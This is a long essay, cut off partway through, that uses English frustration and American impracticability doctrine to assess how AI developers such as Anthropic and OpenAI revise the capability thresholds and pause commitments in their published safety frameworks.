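# Changed-circumstances doctrines in contract and treaty law as a test for revising AI safety commitments

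## What AI developers promised, and when the law lets a promise go

Changed-circumstances doctrines are legal rules that free a party from a promise, or alter what it owes, because circumstances have changed since it made the promise. Courts apply all of them sparingly. English contract law has frustration, and American contract law has impracticability. Treaty law has fundamental change of circumstances, under Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Many civil-law countries (those with codified private law, such as Germany and France) have hardship rules, under which the parties or a court adjust a contract that has become badly unbalanced.

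Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made promises about when they will hold back a dangerous model. Several have since revised those promises, sometimes arguing that the world did not develop as they expected. Contract lawyers are familiar with that argument and know the conditions under which it succeeds. The question is whether those conditions can help in judging an AI developer's reasons.

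### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: those three, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

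Most frameworks have an if-then form. Anthropic (2026) explains that under its original policy, if a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. The "if" is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Many frameworks also include a pause commitment, a stated or implied promise to stop training or deploying models if the required safeguards are not ready.

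One threshold in the Anthropic policy in force during most of 2025, which METR quotes at length, was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model with that ability needed safeguards called the ASL-3 Standard. Before deploying it, Anthropic had to show, among other things, that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one. If it could not yet protect a model with the threshold ability from theft, it would pause the training of any model of equal or greater ability.

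Other developers made looser or stricter promises. Microsoft promised to pause both development and deployment if it met a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models rated High, and during development as well for those rated Critical. For a Critical model, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would suffice. But OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Google DeepMind may treat the security around a model as adequate if it matches what other models with similar capabilities receive, so its standard can change when its rivals' security does. xAI would deploy its model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry.

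METR also found that nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had provisions for updating the framework. METR made this count before February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, as Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

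### The joint pledge at Seoul

A single company wrote each framework. The closest thing to a shared promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East accepted at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The British and South Korean governments secured the pledge. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later.

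The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. If no mitigation could keep a risk below the threshold, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, describes the commitments as voluntary. It also provides that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science is still evolving, and that a company that changes course will say so publicly and give its reasons. This clause covers every numbered paragraph of the pledge, including the promise not to develop or deploy. A signatory may therefore revise even that promise if it publishes an explanation, and the text sets no standard for what the explanation must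 contain.

Some signatories had not published a framework that they could revise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six of them in December 2025, most of a year after the French summit. Four of the six (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) were among the original sixteen signatories.

### The power to amend

The developers openly reserve the power to change their frameworks. OpenAI calls its framework a living document and reviews it at least once a year. Microsoft discusses its framework every six months and says that scientific progress may add or remove requirements. Magic, a small developer of coding models, may raise its thresholds if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe, with board approval and advice from outside experts. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive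 and the officer in charge of the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to oversee its public mission. The company also had to publish the new version before any change took effect and log the differences. None of these four companies needs outside consent to amend its framework.

Anthropic has used the power to amend most visibly. Its version history begins in September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective on 8 July 2026, is the ninth version. METR's *Published company policies* still listed it as the newest in November. Some changes loosened the policy and others tightened it. In May 2025 the company narrowed its security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to approve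 the outside reviewers of its risk reports. The amendments therefore can't all be read as retreats, or all as learning.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers by law to publish a framework and comply with it. Anthropic and OpenAI address such laws in documents separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic still describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

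### Why promises bind, and why there are exceptions

The law starts from the rule that agreements must be kept, or *pacta sunt servanda*, a phrase first found in the writings of Hostiensis, a thirteenth-century cardinal and scholar of church law. Between private parties, the rule means that the terms of a contract work as law for those who made it. Between states, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention makes every treaty in force binding and requires the parties to perform it in good faith. A party that regrets its bargain still has to keep it. It is harder to say what legal force a promise has when one party makes it alone, as with most safety frameworks.

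No developed legal system enforces every promise whatever happens. But suppose a ferry operator promises a village daily crossings for ten years at a fixed fare, and the price of fuel doubles. The operator still has to keep sailing, because anyone who fixes a fare for ten years accepts the risk that costs will rise. Lawyers call this an assumed risk.

Suppose instead that a new dam upstream dries out the river. The operator and the village never discussed this possibility because both took the water for granted, and they would have made no bargain without it. The water is therefore part of the basis of the promise, and making the operator pay for every missed crossing would enforce a deal that neither side thought it was making. But if the operator built the dam, the change is self-induced, and courts normally give no relief to a party that caused the change it relies on.

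There is an equally good reason to keep the exception narrow. A promise matters most when the person who made it would rather not keep it. If rising costs or a better offer elsewhere were enough to end the ferry contract, the villagers could not safely take jobs across the river. Legal systems weigh these reasons differently. Some have excused little beyond outright impossibility, while others allow a judge to rewrite the terms, but all require more than inconvenience.

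### Performance, breach, amendment and release

A simple, invented pledge is easier to reason about than real frameworks, which are long and full of qualifications. In this example, a developer promises not to deploy any model above capability threshold X until safeguard Y is in place. X might be the ability to guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon, and Y might be a set of filters that block such help even under determined attack. The pledge has no amendment clause and no exit clause, which is a term that sets out in advance when and how a party may depart from its commitment.

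The developer now finishes a model above X before Y is built. If it keeps the model back, it is performing the pledge, because it promised to delay, even if the wait is long and expensive and may look like a sign that the pledge has failed. If it deploys the model, it is in breach, though it may have reasons that lessen the blame.

Amendment changes the promise itself. Amending an ordinary contract takes the agreement of both sides, but a developer that has reserved the power to amend can act alone. It can replace "until Y is in place" with something weaker, publish the new text and then deploy without breaking its promise. But a developer that must publish changes before they take effect is in breach if it deploys under the new terms before publishing them, even if it publishes them the next day.

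A developer may breach a commitment and then amend the same term. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. The new version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic called the old definition of the interval ambiguous, but it listed the delay as a failure to meet the letter of the policy. The late evaluations were therefore a breach, though a trivial one, and the amendment did not cure it.

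Release is the ending or suspension of an obligation without breach. It differs from amendment because the party that made the promise cannot change the text. The wording stays the same, but a general rule of law ends or suspends the obligation because of what has happened. The party seeking release must show that the rule's conditions are met, and a court or tribunal can decide if the other side disputes this. A company that amends its own policy does not have to prove that such conditions are met or defend the change before a court or tribunal.

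### The puzzle, and four events to test it on

A developer that can amend its safety framework at will does not need to be legally released from its commitments. If a commitment proves too expensive, the developer can delete it, and no judge will ask whether the expense was foreseeable. The changed-circumstances doctrines therefore cannot settle whether a developer is still bound by its framework, as they do for parties to a contract. At most, they can serve as a standard for judging the reasons a developer gives for an amendment.

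Developers used the language of promising, so their policies need such a standard even though everyone knew from the start that they could change. In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. People outside the company had some reason to rely on those words, and they have few other means of telling a sensible correction from a retreat. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, found that frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. The Seoul signatories promised to give reasons for changes, and someone needs a standard for deciding which reasons are good.

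Four events put the example pledge under strain, and each resembles an argument that developers have made or could make.

- Rivals deploy without Y. Other companies, which never made the pledge, put models above X on the market with no comparable safeguard, and the developer that waits loses customers and influence.
- The cost of Y multiplies. The developer had a budget for Y when it made the pledge. Y now costs ten times as much, or needs help that only a government can give.
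- A co-signatory defects. Several developers made the pledge together, as at Seoul, and one of them deploys in open disregard of it.
- The tests cannot show whether the model has crossed X. The developer runs every evaluation it planned, and the results settle nothing.

The last of these has already happened. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone did not show that the risk was high. The evidence from a long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies ended. Similarly, OpenAI reported in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet deployed, had reached the Critical level.

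## Frustration of contract in English law

Frustration ends a contract when a later event, for which neither party is responsible, makes performance radically different from what they agreed. For more than two hundred years before accepting such a rule, English judges held people to their contracts even when war or accident had made performance pointless.

### From Paradine v Jane to the burnt music hall

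In *Paradine v Jane* (1647), a landlord sued his tenant, Jane, for unpaid rent. Jane replied that Prince Rupert's army had driven him off the land during the Civil War and kept him out for more than three years. The judges made him pay. They reasoned that the law may excuse a person from a duty it imposes, but someone who takes on a duty by contract must perform it whatever accident happens, because he could have written in an exception. They added that a tenant who keeps the windfalls of a lease should also bear its losses.

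The old rule was harsh on anyone who failed to foresee a particular disaster. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), Taylor had agreed to pay £100 a day to use the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall for concerts on four days in the summer of 1861. The hall burnt down before the first concert, through nobody's fault, and Taylor sued Caldwell for the money he had wasted on preparations. Caldwell had promised a hall and made no exception for fire, so under the old rule he should have lost. Mr Justice Blackburn excused him, reasoning that both men knew from the start that the concerts could take place only if the hall was still standing. The judge therefore read into the contract an implied condition that excused both parties if the hall perished without the fault of either.

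But parties who never thought about a fire can't really have agreed on what should happen after one. Lord Reid illustrated the difficulty in the House of Lords case *Davis Contractors Ltd v Fareham Urban District Council* (1956) with an earlier judge's example. A tiger escapes from a travelling menagerie, and the milk girl fails to deliver the milk. The milkman may well have an excuse, but it is far-fetched to claim that his contract contained the unwritten words "tiger days excepted".

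### Davis Contractors and the "radically different" test

Davis Contractors agreed in July 1946 to build 78 houses for Fareham's council within eight months. Skilled workers were scarce throughout, bricks and timber were hard to get, and the winter brought an exceptionally long frost. The work took 22 months. It cost the builders £115,233, and the council paid them £94,424, the contract price with agreed adjustments. The builders argued that the labour shortage had ended the contract, so the council owed them a reasonable sum for the work instead of the fixed price. An arbitrator agreed and awarded them about £17,000 more.

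The House of Lords refused to release them. Lord Radcliffe set out the test that English courts still use. A contract is frustrated if, through neither side's fault, a duty under it is now "incapable of being performed", in the sense that new circumstances would make performance "a thing radically different from that which was undertaken by the contract". He summed this up with a line adapted from Virgil, *non haec in foedera veni*, which he translated as "It was not this that I promised to do."

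A contract can be "incapable of being performed" even when performance is physically possible, if performance has become a different thing from what the parties agreed. Lord Reid asked whether the builders' job had become a different kind of job, and found that it had only become more onerous. Lord Radcliffe held that hardship, inconvenience and financial loss do not by themselves amount to frustration.

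Lord Radcliffe also took a narrow view of what can count as the basis of the promise. The arbitrator had found that both sides contracted on the basis that there would be enough labour. Lord Radcliffe replied that when one party asks for completion in eight months and the other agrees, both naturally assume that it can be done. Most contracts involve a similar assumption, so he held that frustration requires a good deal more. The parties must have made their bargain on the footing that a particular state of affairs would continue.

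The supply of labour did not qualify, because both parties could see in 1946 that it might run short. The builders had sent a covering letter that made their tender subject to adequate supplies of labour, but the final contract left that condition out. The contract adjusted the price if wages or the cost of certain materials rose, but no clause protected the builders from the cost of a labour shortage, so they had assumed that risk.

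The House of Lords took the same approach to a longer sea voyage in *Tsakiroglou v Noblee Thorl* (1961). The sellers had agreed to ship groundnuts from Port Sudan to Hamburg in November or December 1956. The Suez Canal closed at the start of November, leaving only the route round the Cape of Good Hope, which was more than twice as long and roughly doubled the freight cost. The sellers shipped nothing and claimed frustration, but they lost because the contract named no route and fixed no date of arrival, and the nuts would have survived the longer trip. American law is more open, at least in theory, to arguments based on extra cost.

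### When a lost purpose counts

Sometimes both parties can still do exactly what they promised, at the agreed price, but one of them no longer has any use for what the other promised. Two cases on this point arose when King Edward VII fell ill in June 1902, just before his coronation, and the celebrations could not go ahead as planned.

In *Krell v Henry* (1903), Henry had agreed to pay £75 to use a flat in Pall Mall during the daytime on 26 and 27 June, when the coronation processions were due to pass its windows. The processions were postponed, and Henry refused to pay the balance. The Court of Appeal held that he did not owe it. He could still have used the flat, but both parties had understood that he was paying to watch the processions, even though their written agreement did not mention them.

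In *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton* (1903), Hutton hired a steamboat to take paying passengers to see the King's naval review and to cruise round the fleet. The review did not take place, but the ships remained at anchor. The same court held Hutton to the contract because his passengers could still tour the fleet and the business venture of filling the boat was his alone.

In the High Court's *Canary Wharf (BP4) T1 Limited v European Medicines Agency* (2019), Mr Justice Marcus Smith distinguished the two cases by asking whether a lower price would resolve the complaint. If it would, the party has only made a bad bargain. Hutton had paid a premium for a popular day, and a lower hire charge would have resolved his complaint. Henry would have had no view of a procession however little he paid. The judge compared Hutton to a passenger who hires a cab to Epsom at an inflated price on Derby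 day. If the race does not take place, the passenger still owes the fare, because the reason for the trip did not matter to the driver.

The distinction between the cases is thin. Krell also charged what the coronation allowed him to charge, and the judge accepted that a hotel which merely raised its room rates for those days would have been in a different position. The difference is that Krell was selling a view of the procession. A party that relies on lost purpose must therefore show that the purpose was part of the bargain itself and that almost nothing of it remains.

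### Self-induced change

Lord Radcliffe's test applies only if neither party is in default, but a party can lose the doctrine's protection without doing anything blameworthy. Maritime National Fish, a Canadian company, had chartered a trawler called the *St Cuthbert*, which fished with an otter trawl, a kind of net that required a licence. The company operated five such trawlers but could get only three licences. It chose three of its other boats and then claimed that the lack of a licence had frustrated the charter of the *St Cuthbert*. In 1935 the Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, rejected the claim because the company had chosen not to license the *St Cuthbert*, and its reasons for that choice did not matter.

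*The Super Servant Two* (1990) is harsher. A company had agreed to carry a drilling rig on one of two barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. It assigned the second barge to the job and committed the first to other customers. The second barge sank. The company would probably have had to break its other contracts to carry the rig on the first, yet the Court of Appeal treated the frustration as self-induced because the company had chosen how to divide its barges among its customers. Lord Justice Bingham stated as settled law that frustration should not be due to the "act or election" of the party that relies on it. Marcus Smith later explained the result by noting that the company could have kept some spare capacity.

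A seller that relies on someone else's goods runs a similar risk. In *CTI Group Inc v Transclear SA*, a 2007 High Court case, the seller's expected supplier never delivered. The supplier owed the seller no legal duty to deliver, so the failure was not the seller's fault. The seller still lost, because anyone who makes an unqualified promise to sell goods of a general kind bears the risk that the expected source will fail.

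### The Sea Angel and degrees of foreseeability

English courts have not gone so far as to hold that a foreseeable event can never frustrate a contract, even though the parties could have provided for it. The leading modern authority is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Edwinton Commercial Corporation v Tsavliris Russ Worldwide Salvage Towage Ltd* (2007), usually called *The Sea Angel* after the ship in the case.

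Tsavliris, a salvage company, chartered the *Sea Angel* for 20 days in 2003 to take oil off a tanker that had run aground near Karachi. When the work was over and only the ship's return remained, the port authority unlawfully detained the ship for about three months. Tsavliris argued that the delay had frustrated the charter and ended its duty to pay the daily hire.

The trial judge accepted that by mid-October the likely delay was long enough, compared with the time left on the charter, to make a realistic case for frustration. But he found that other facts outweighed the delay. Trouble with port authorities is a known risk of salvage, and under the charter Tsavliris had taken responsibility for getting the ship into and out of Pakistan. Tsavliris had decided to negotiate first, and its managing director expected that to take about three months. Nobody had yet applied to a Pakistani court,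 which could probably have dealt with the matter in four to six weeks. The Court of Appeal dismissed Tsavliris's appeal.

The trial judge found no proof that the parties had foreseen an unreasonable detention, but he held that they could have. He treated this as "an important contributing factor" and declined to say whether it would have been enough alone. Lord Justice Rix, who gave the leading judgment on appeal, agreed that foreseeability is a matter of degree. Almost any event is foreseeable to some extent, but the less foreseeable the event's type and impact, the more it helps the party claiming frustration.

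Rix started from Lord Radcliffe's test. In a passage that the High Court adopted in *Canary Wharf*, he held that a court has to weigh several factors together. It begins with the terms of the contract, its context, and what both parties knew and expected about risk when they made it. It then considers the nature of the event and what the parties could reasonably predict about future performance. Finally, it checks the result against the demands of justice, though this does not allow a judge to excuse a party for hardship alone. Rix held that expense or delay is not enough without "a break in identity" between the contract as the parties conceived it and its performance in the new circumstances.

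Tsavliris had relied on cases from the First World War, in which judges readily found that the requisition of a ship ended its charter. According to the marine insurer Steamship Mutual, Rix thought these cases were of little help because nobody can negotiate a way out of a war. In a dispute with a port, by contrast, the party that wants release should normally have tried the remedies available to it.

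### Brexit and a 25-year lease

*Canary Wharf* applied the whole approach to Brexit, an event that nearly everyone regarded as extraordinary. The European Medicines Agency, an EU regulator, had its headquarters in London under a 25-year lease that ran until June 2039, with no break clause allowing it to leave early. In August 2017 the agency told its landlord that it would treat Brexit as frustrating the lease. The EU then ordered it to move to Amsterdam, and it faced paying for two headquarters at once. Its London rent and service charges were €17.7 million in 2017.

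The agency's main argument was that, once Britain left, an EU body would have no legal power to use or deal with the building. Marcus Smith held that it would still have that power, and that English law does not end a lease because a foreign law limits what the tenant may do. He added that, even if he was wrong about both, the frustration would have been self-induced. The EU could have made proper arrangements for winding down the agency's position in London when it ordered the move, and the agency could not rely on that order while disclaiming responsibility for its contents.

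The agency argued in the alternative that Brexit had destroyed the parties' shared purpose of providing it with a permanent headquarters. The judge called Brexit a "seismic event" and accepted that it was no more than a theoretical possibility in August 2011, when the parties committed themselves to the lease. But he warned that whether an event was foreseeable can depend on how one describes it. Although nobody could be blamed for failing to plan for Brexit, it was foreseeable that over 25 years something beyond the agency's control might force it to leave, and the lease dealt with that. The agency could transfer the lease or sublet the building on strict terms, and if it found no taker it had to go on paying.

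The history of the negotiations also counted against the agency. It had asked for a break clause, failed to get one, and accepted the long term and a package of rent incentives. The landlord was willing to fit out the building to the agency's needs only as far as this did not make the property harder to let to others. In the judge's view, these were rival commercial aims, and the parties had no common purpose beyond the terms they signed. He therefore found that Brexit would not frustrate the lease. The agency later sublet the space and dropped its appeal, so no higher court examined his reasoning.

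More recent cases have not made release from a contract easier to obtain. In 2021 the High Court ordered commercial tenants to pay rent for periods when Covid rules had closed their premises, and rejected the idea that frustration could temporarily suspend a lease. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), the Supreme Court decided a sanctions dispute based on the wording of a force majeure clause, which excuses performance after specified kinds of event, and did not change the test for frustration.

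### What happens after frustration

Frustration ends the whole contract for both parties as soon as the frustrating event occurs. Neither has to give notice, and the court has no discretion about the result. It can't suspend the contract for a year, raise the price or substitute an easier duty. If the builders in *Davis* had succeeded, the council would have lost the protection of its fixed price. Bingham said the doctrine should be kept "within very narrow limits" because it ends the contract.

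Because frustration ends a contract automatically, there must also be a date on which the contract ended. In *Davis*, Lord Reid thought that frustration might perhaps result from gradual change, but he would first want to know when the contract ended. He could find no point during the 22 months at which the builders could have told the council that the old contract was over.

Parliament softened the financial consequences of frustration in the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943. Under the old common law, losses stayed where they were when the contract ended. In *Chandler v Webster* (1904), another coronation case, the hirer of a room had agreed to pay the full price in advance and had paid £100 of it. The court refused him a refund and made him pay the rest, although Henry did not have to pay his balance because it was due later. The House of Lords overruled *Chandler* in 1942, the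 year before the Act.

Under the Act, a party can recover money it paid before the frustrating event and need not pay sums that were already due. The court may let the other side keep or recover something for its expenses, up to the amount paid or due before the event. If one party has received a valuable benefit other than money, the court may order it to pay a just sum, up to the value of the benefit. In *Gamerco v ICM/Fair Warning* (1995), a promoter had paid $412,500 in advance for a Guns N' Roses concert in Madrid, and the authorities then declared the stadium unsafe. Both sides had spent money on preparations, but the judge ordered full repayment with no deduction for the band's expenses. The Act gives courts no power to keep a frustrated contract in force on altered terms.

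### Rivals deploy without safeguard Y

A rival has put a model above threshold X on the market without safeguard Y, and the developer that made the example pledge wants to be released from the pledge. Suppose an English court treated the pledge as a contract. The developer could still perform it by withholding its own model. Losing customers while it waits makes performance more expensive, as the labour shortage did in Fareham, but under *Davis* and *Tsakiroglou* added expense alone does not frustrate a contract.

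The developer's better argument is that the pledge no longer serves its purpose, which depends on what that purpose was. If the purpose was to ensure that the developer's own model never helps anyone make a biological weapon, waiting achieves as much as it did before the rival's decision.

The purpose might instead be to keep such help out of everyone's reach. In that case, the rival has usually defeated it only in part. A second unprotected model would still add to the danger if the rival's model is less capable, available to few customers, or likely to be withdrawn within weeks. The developer is then in the position of Hutton, who could still tour the fleet after the naval review was cancelled. The situation is closest to *Krell* if the rival has published a model that gives the same help and that anyone can copy and run. No one can recall such a model, and withholding a similar one may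 protect hardly anyone.

Even then, the developer would have to show that the wider purpose was part of the bargain. The example pledge does not mention rivals, and a member of the public could fairly read it as a promise about the developer's own conduct. Under Marcus Smith's test about price, the developer's complaint is about a bad bargain if being paid for all the revenue it lost by waiting would satisfy it. The developer may answer that it also wants influence over how the industry develops, which money can't replace. But that influence is the developer's own aim, as a full boat was Hutton's, unless the pledge made it a shared one.

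Foreseeability also weighs against releasing the developer from its commitment. The developer may not have foreseen which company would deploy first, or with what model, but as in *Canary Wharf*, the broader description of the event matters more. A competitor moving faster and taking less care was an obvious possibility in a competitive industry, and the developer could have written an exception for it. A court would also ask why Y was not ready. If the developer had moved the engineers building Y to work on the model itself, it would resemble the company that committed its other barge elsewhere.

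A court would therefore almost certainly hold the developer to the pledge, with some doubt only where a freely copied model has made waiting pointless. Competitors usually bring about that situation gradually, by releasing a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, so Lord Reid's question about the date would be hard to answer. If the developer did succeed, it would get more relief than it needed, because the whole pledge would end for every future model, including one far more dangerous than anything its rivals had released. The court could not replace Y with a weaker safeguard.

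## Impracticability and frustration of purpose in American law

American law will, in principle, excuse a party whose promise has become far too expensive to keep. The doctrine of impracticability applies when an event contrary to a basic assumption of the contract makes performance unreasonably burdensome. Frustration of purpose is a separate rule for cases like *Krell v Henry*, in which a party can still perform but no longer gets what it was paying for. The practical difference from English law is small, because American judges have seldom found a cost high enough to excuse performance.

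### The elements of the two rules

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute, and its article on sales of goods is law in every state except Louisiana. Under New York's version of section 2-615, published in the New York State Senate's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions* (2014), a seller that delivers late or not at all is not in breach if performance became impracticable because of an event whose non-occurrence was "a basic assumption on which the contract was made". Complying in good faith with a government order also excuses the seller, even if the order later proves invalid. Neither excuse applies to a seller that accepted a greater obligation in the contract.

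In return, the seller must tell its buyers in good time that the goods will be late or will not come. If it can still supply part of what it owes, as when a grower loses half a crop, it must divide that part among its customers in a fair and reasonable way and tell each buyer how much to expect. It may set some aside for regular customers who have no current contract and for its own manufacturing.

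For other contracts, courts often turn to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a 1981 summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers. Section 261 discharges a party's duty if, after the contract is made, an event contrary to a basic assumption of the contract makes performance impracticable without that party's fault. Section 265 discharges the duty under the same conditions if the event substantially frustrates the party's principal purpose. Under both sections, the party stays bound if the contract or the circumstances show that it accepted the risk.

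Under section 269, a temporary obstacle normally only suspends the duty, an option English courts do not have. The duty revives once the obstacle has gone, unless performing it late would be materially more burdensome than if the obstacle had never arisen. The actor Gene Autry still owed a film studio several pictures when he joined the armed forces in 1942. In *Autry v Republic Productions* (1947), the California Supreme Court held that he did not have to make them after the war, because the delay had made the old terms substantially more burdensome.

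### Gravel under water

The American rule on cost owes much to a dispute over gravel for a concrete bridge in South Pasadena. In 1911 the builders, Howard and his partners, agreed to take all the gravel and earth they needed from Mineral Park's land, mostly at five cents a cubic yard. They took 50,131 cubic yards and got the other 50,869 elsewhere. The land held plenty more, but it lay below the water level. The builders would have had to dig it out with a steam dredger and then dry it, at ten or twelve times the usual cost per yard.

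In *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard* (1916), the California Supreme Court excused the defendants from taking the rest of the gravel. Justice Sloss adopted the rule that a thing is impracticable when a party can do it only "at an excessive and unreasonable cost". Higher costs than expected, or even a loss, would not be enough. But he saw no practical difference between land with no gravel and land where taking the gravel would cost ten or twelve times the usual amount.

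Both parties had assumed, without calculating, that the land held enough gravel within reach, and no event changed the land after they signed. The Restatement covers such mistaken assumptions about existing facts in a separate section, under much the same conditions.

### The three steps in Transatlantic

The most influential modern statement of impracticability arose from a dispute over a voyage during the Suez crisis. On 2 October 1956, Transatlantic agreed to carry a cargo of American government wheat from the Gulf coast to Iran. The contract did not specify a route. The Suez Canal closed a month later, while the ship was at sea, and the detour round the Cape added about 3,000 miles to a 10,000-mile voyage. Transatlantic collected the agreed price of $305,842.92 and sued for another $43,972, an increase of about 14 per cent.

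In *Transatlantic Financing Corporation v. United States of America*, Judge Wright (1966) set out three conditions for relief. Something unexpected must have happened, the risk of it must not have been allocated to either party by the agreement or by custom, and it must have made performance commercially impracticable.

Transatlantic met the first condition, because both sides had expected the ship to take the usual route through Suez. The second was harder to meet, because Egypt had nationalised the canal company in July and people in the shipping trade knew that the canal might become dangerous. One could easily conclude that a carrier that signed in October without a Suez clause had accepted the risk.

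Wright reasoned that Transatlantic could have known of the danger without accepting the risk that the canal would close. People who can see a risk do not always provide for it, "sometimes because they cannot agree, often simply because they are too busy". Knowing about one danger also does not prove acceptance of another, and even a confrontation over nationalisation need not have ended with a blocked canal. But Wright took this knowledge as a sign that Transatlantic was willing to take on abnormal risks, so he applied a stricter standard at the third step than he would have applied to an unforeseen event.

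Transatlantic's claim failed at that step. The wheat could survive the longer voyage, and the ship and crew were fit for it. The company could insure against the canal's closure at least as easily as the government could, and it was better placed to estimate the cost of other routes. Only the extra expense remained, and 14 per cent over the contract price was not enough to make performance impracticable.

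Other judges have inferred more from a contract's silence. In *Lloyd v Murphy* (1944), a car dealer signed a five-year lease in Beverly Hills in August 1941, mainly to sell new cars. In January 1942 the federal government restricted new car sales because of the war. The landlords offered to lower the rent and lift the limits on how he used the site, but he left and claimed frustration. Justice Roger Traynor held him to the lease. The car industry was already converting to military production when the dealer signed, so he could have foreseen restrictions. Traynor reasoned that if a risk was foreseeable and the contract doesn't address it, a court can infer that the promisor assumed it. The site also remained valuable, and the dealer could still sell some new cars.

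Traynor's approach gives parties a reason to write exceptions into their contracts and is easier for courts to apply, while Wright's fits better with how people negotiate. Under either approach, a party that foresaw the danger is worse off than one that did not.

### Uranium at one and a half times the price

In 1973 Atlas, a mining company, agreed to supply an Iowa electricity company with about 700,000 pounds of uranium concentrate over four years. Between 1972 and 1977 the market price rose from $5.95 to $43 a pound. Atlas's production costs also rose, and the company asked a federal court in Iowa to raise the contract price. It blamed the Arab oil embargo, inflation, new safety and environmental rules, and turmoil in the uranium market.

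Chief Judge McManus (1978) twice refused to grant Atlas relief in *Iowa Elec. Light and Power Co. v. Atlas Corp*. In his first opinion, he found that Atlas had caused part of the increase in its costs. When uranium became more valuable, processing poorer ore became profitable, and that ore cost more per pound of uranium. Atlas had to show that it had not contributed to the increase, or at least how much of the increase came from outside events it could not have foreseen, but it did neither.

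Atlas then reorganised its evidence, and McManus calculated the costs himself. He put them at $13.70 a pound, 52.2 per cent above the average contract price of about $9, for a loss of roughly $2.7 million. He ruled that this still did not justify "so drastic a remedy for a bad deal". Atlas had been in the best position to protect itself, and it had since spread the risk of its losses through highly profitable new contracts with other buyers.

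An appeal court reversed the judgment for a reason unrelated to impracticability. Judge Ross (1979) explained in *Iowa Electric Light and Power Company, Appellee, v. Atlas Corporation, Appellant* that the Iowa court had no jurisdiction over Atlas. Other judges are therefore not bound by McManus's reasoning, though they may still find it persuasive.

### ALCOA v Essex: the court that rewrote the price

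In 1967 ALCOA agreed to turn Essex's alumina, a refined ore, into aluminium until the end of 1983. The price began at 15 cents a pound and would rise by a formula, one part of which followed a government index of wholesale prices and was meant to cover costs other than labour. ALCOA had designed the formula with the help of the economist Alan Greenspan, and both companies had checked the index's record before signing. ALCOA aimed to earn about four cents a pound.

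From 1973, oil prices and pollution controls pushed up the cost of electricity, the main non-labour cost of making aluminium. By 1978 ALCOA's non-labour costs had reached 574 per cent of their 1967 level, while the index had about doubled. ALCOA lost more than ten cents on every pound that year and expected to lose over $75 million by the end of the contract. Essex was reselling some of the metal for about twice what it had cost.

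In *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc.* (1980), Judge Teitelbaum found for ALCOA on three grounds: mutual mistake, impracticability and frustration of purpose. Essex had a good argument that ALCOA had accepted the risk of the index lagging behind its costs, since Essex had obtained a ceiling on the price and ALCOA had not asked for a floor. Teitelbaum answered that people who knowingly accept some uncertainty are not accepting every possible outcome. He held that ALCOA had accepted only a limited risk, because both sides had expected its profit to stay between roughly one and seven cents a pound and would have thought anything outside that range highly unlikely.

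He also distinguished the cases that Essex cited. In *Publicker Industries v Union Carbide* (1975), a chemical maker's costs had risen by about 75 per cent. The judge refused relief and knew of no case in which an increase of less than 100 per cent had been enough. In *Eastern Air Lines v Gulf Oil* (1975), the court limited relief to events that nobody could foresee. Teitelbaum preferred Wright's more flexible view, but he did not need to choose because he found that nobody could have foreseen, in commercial terms, such a wide gap.

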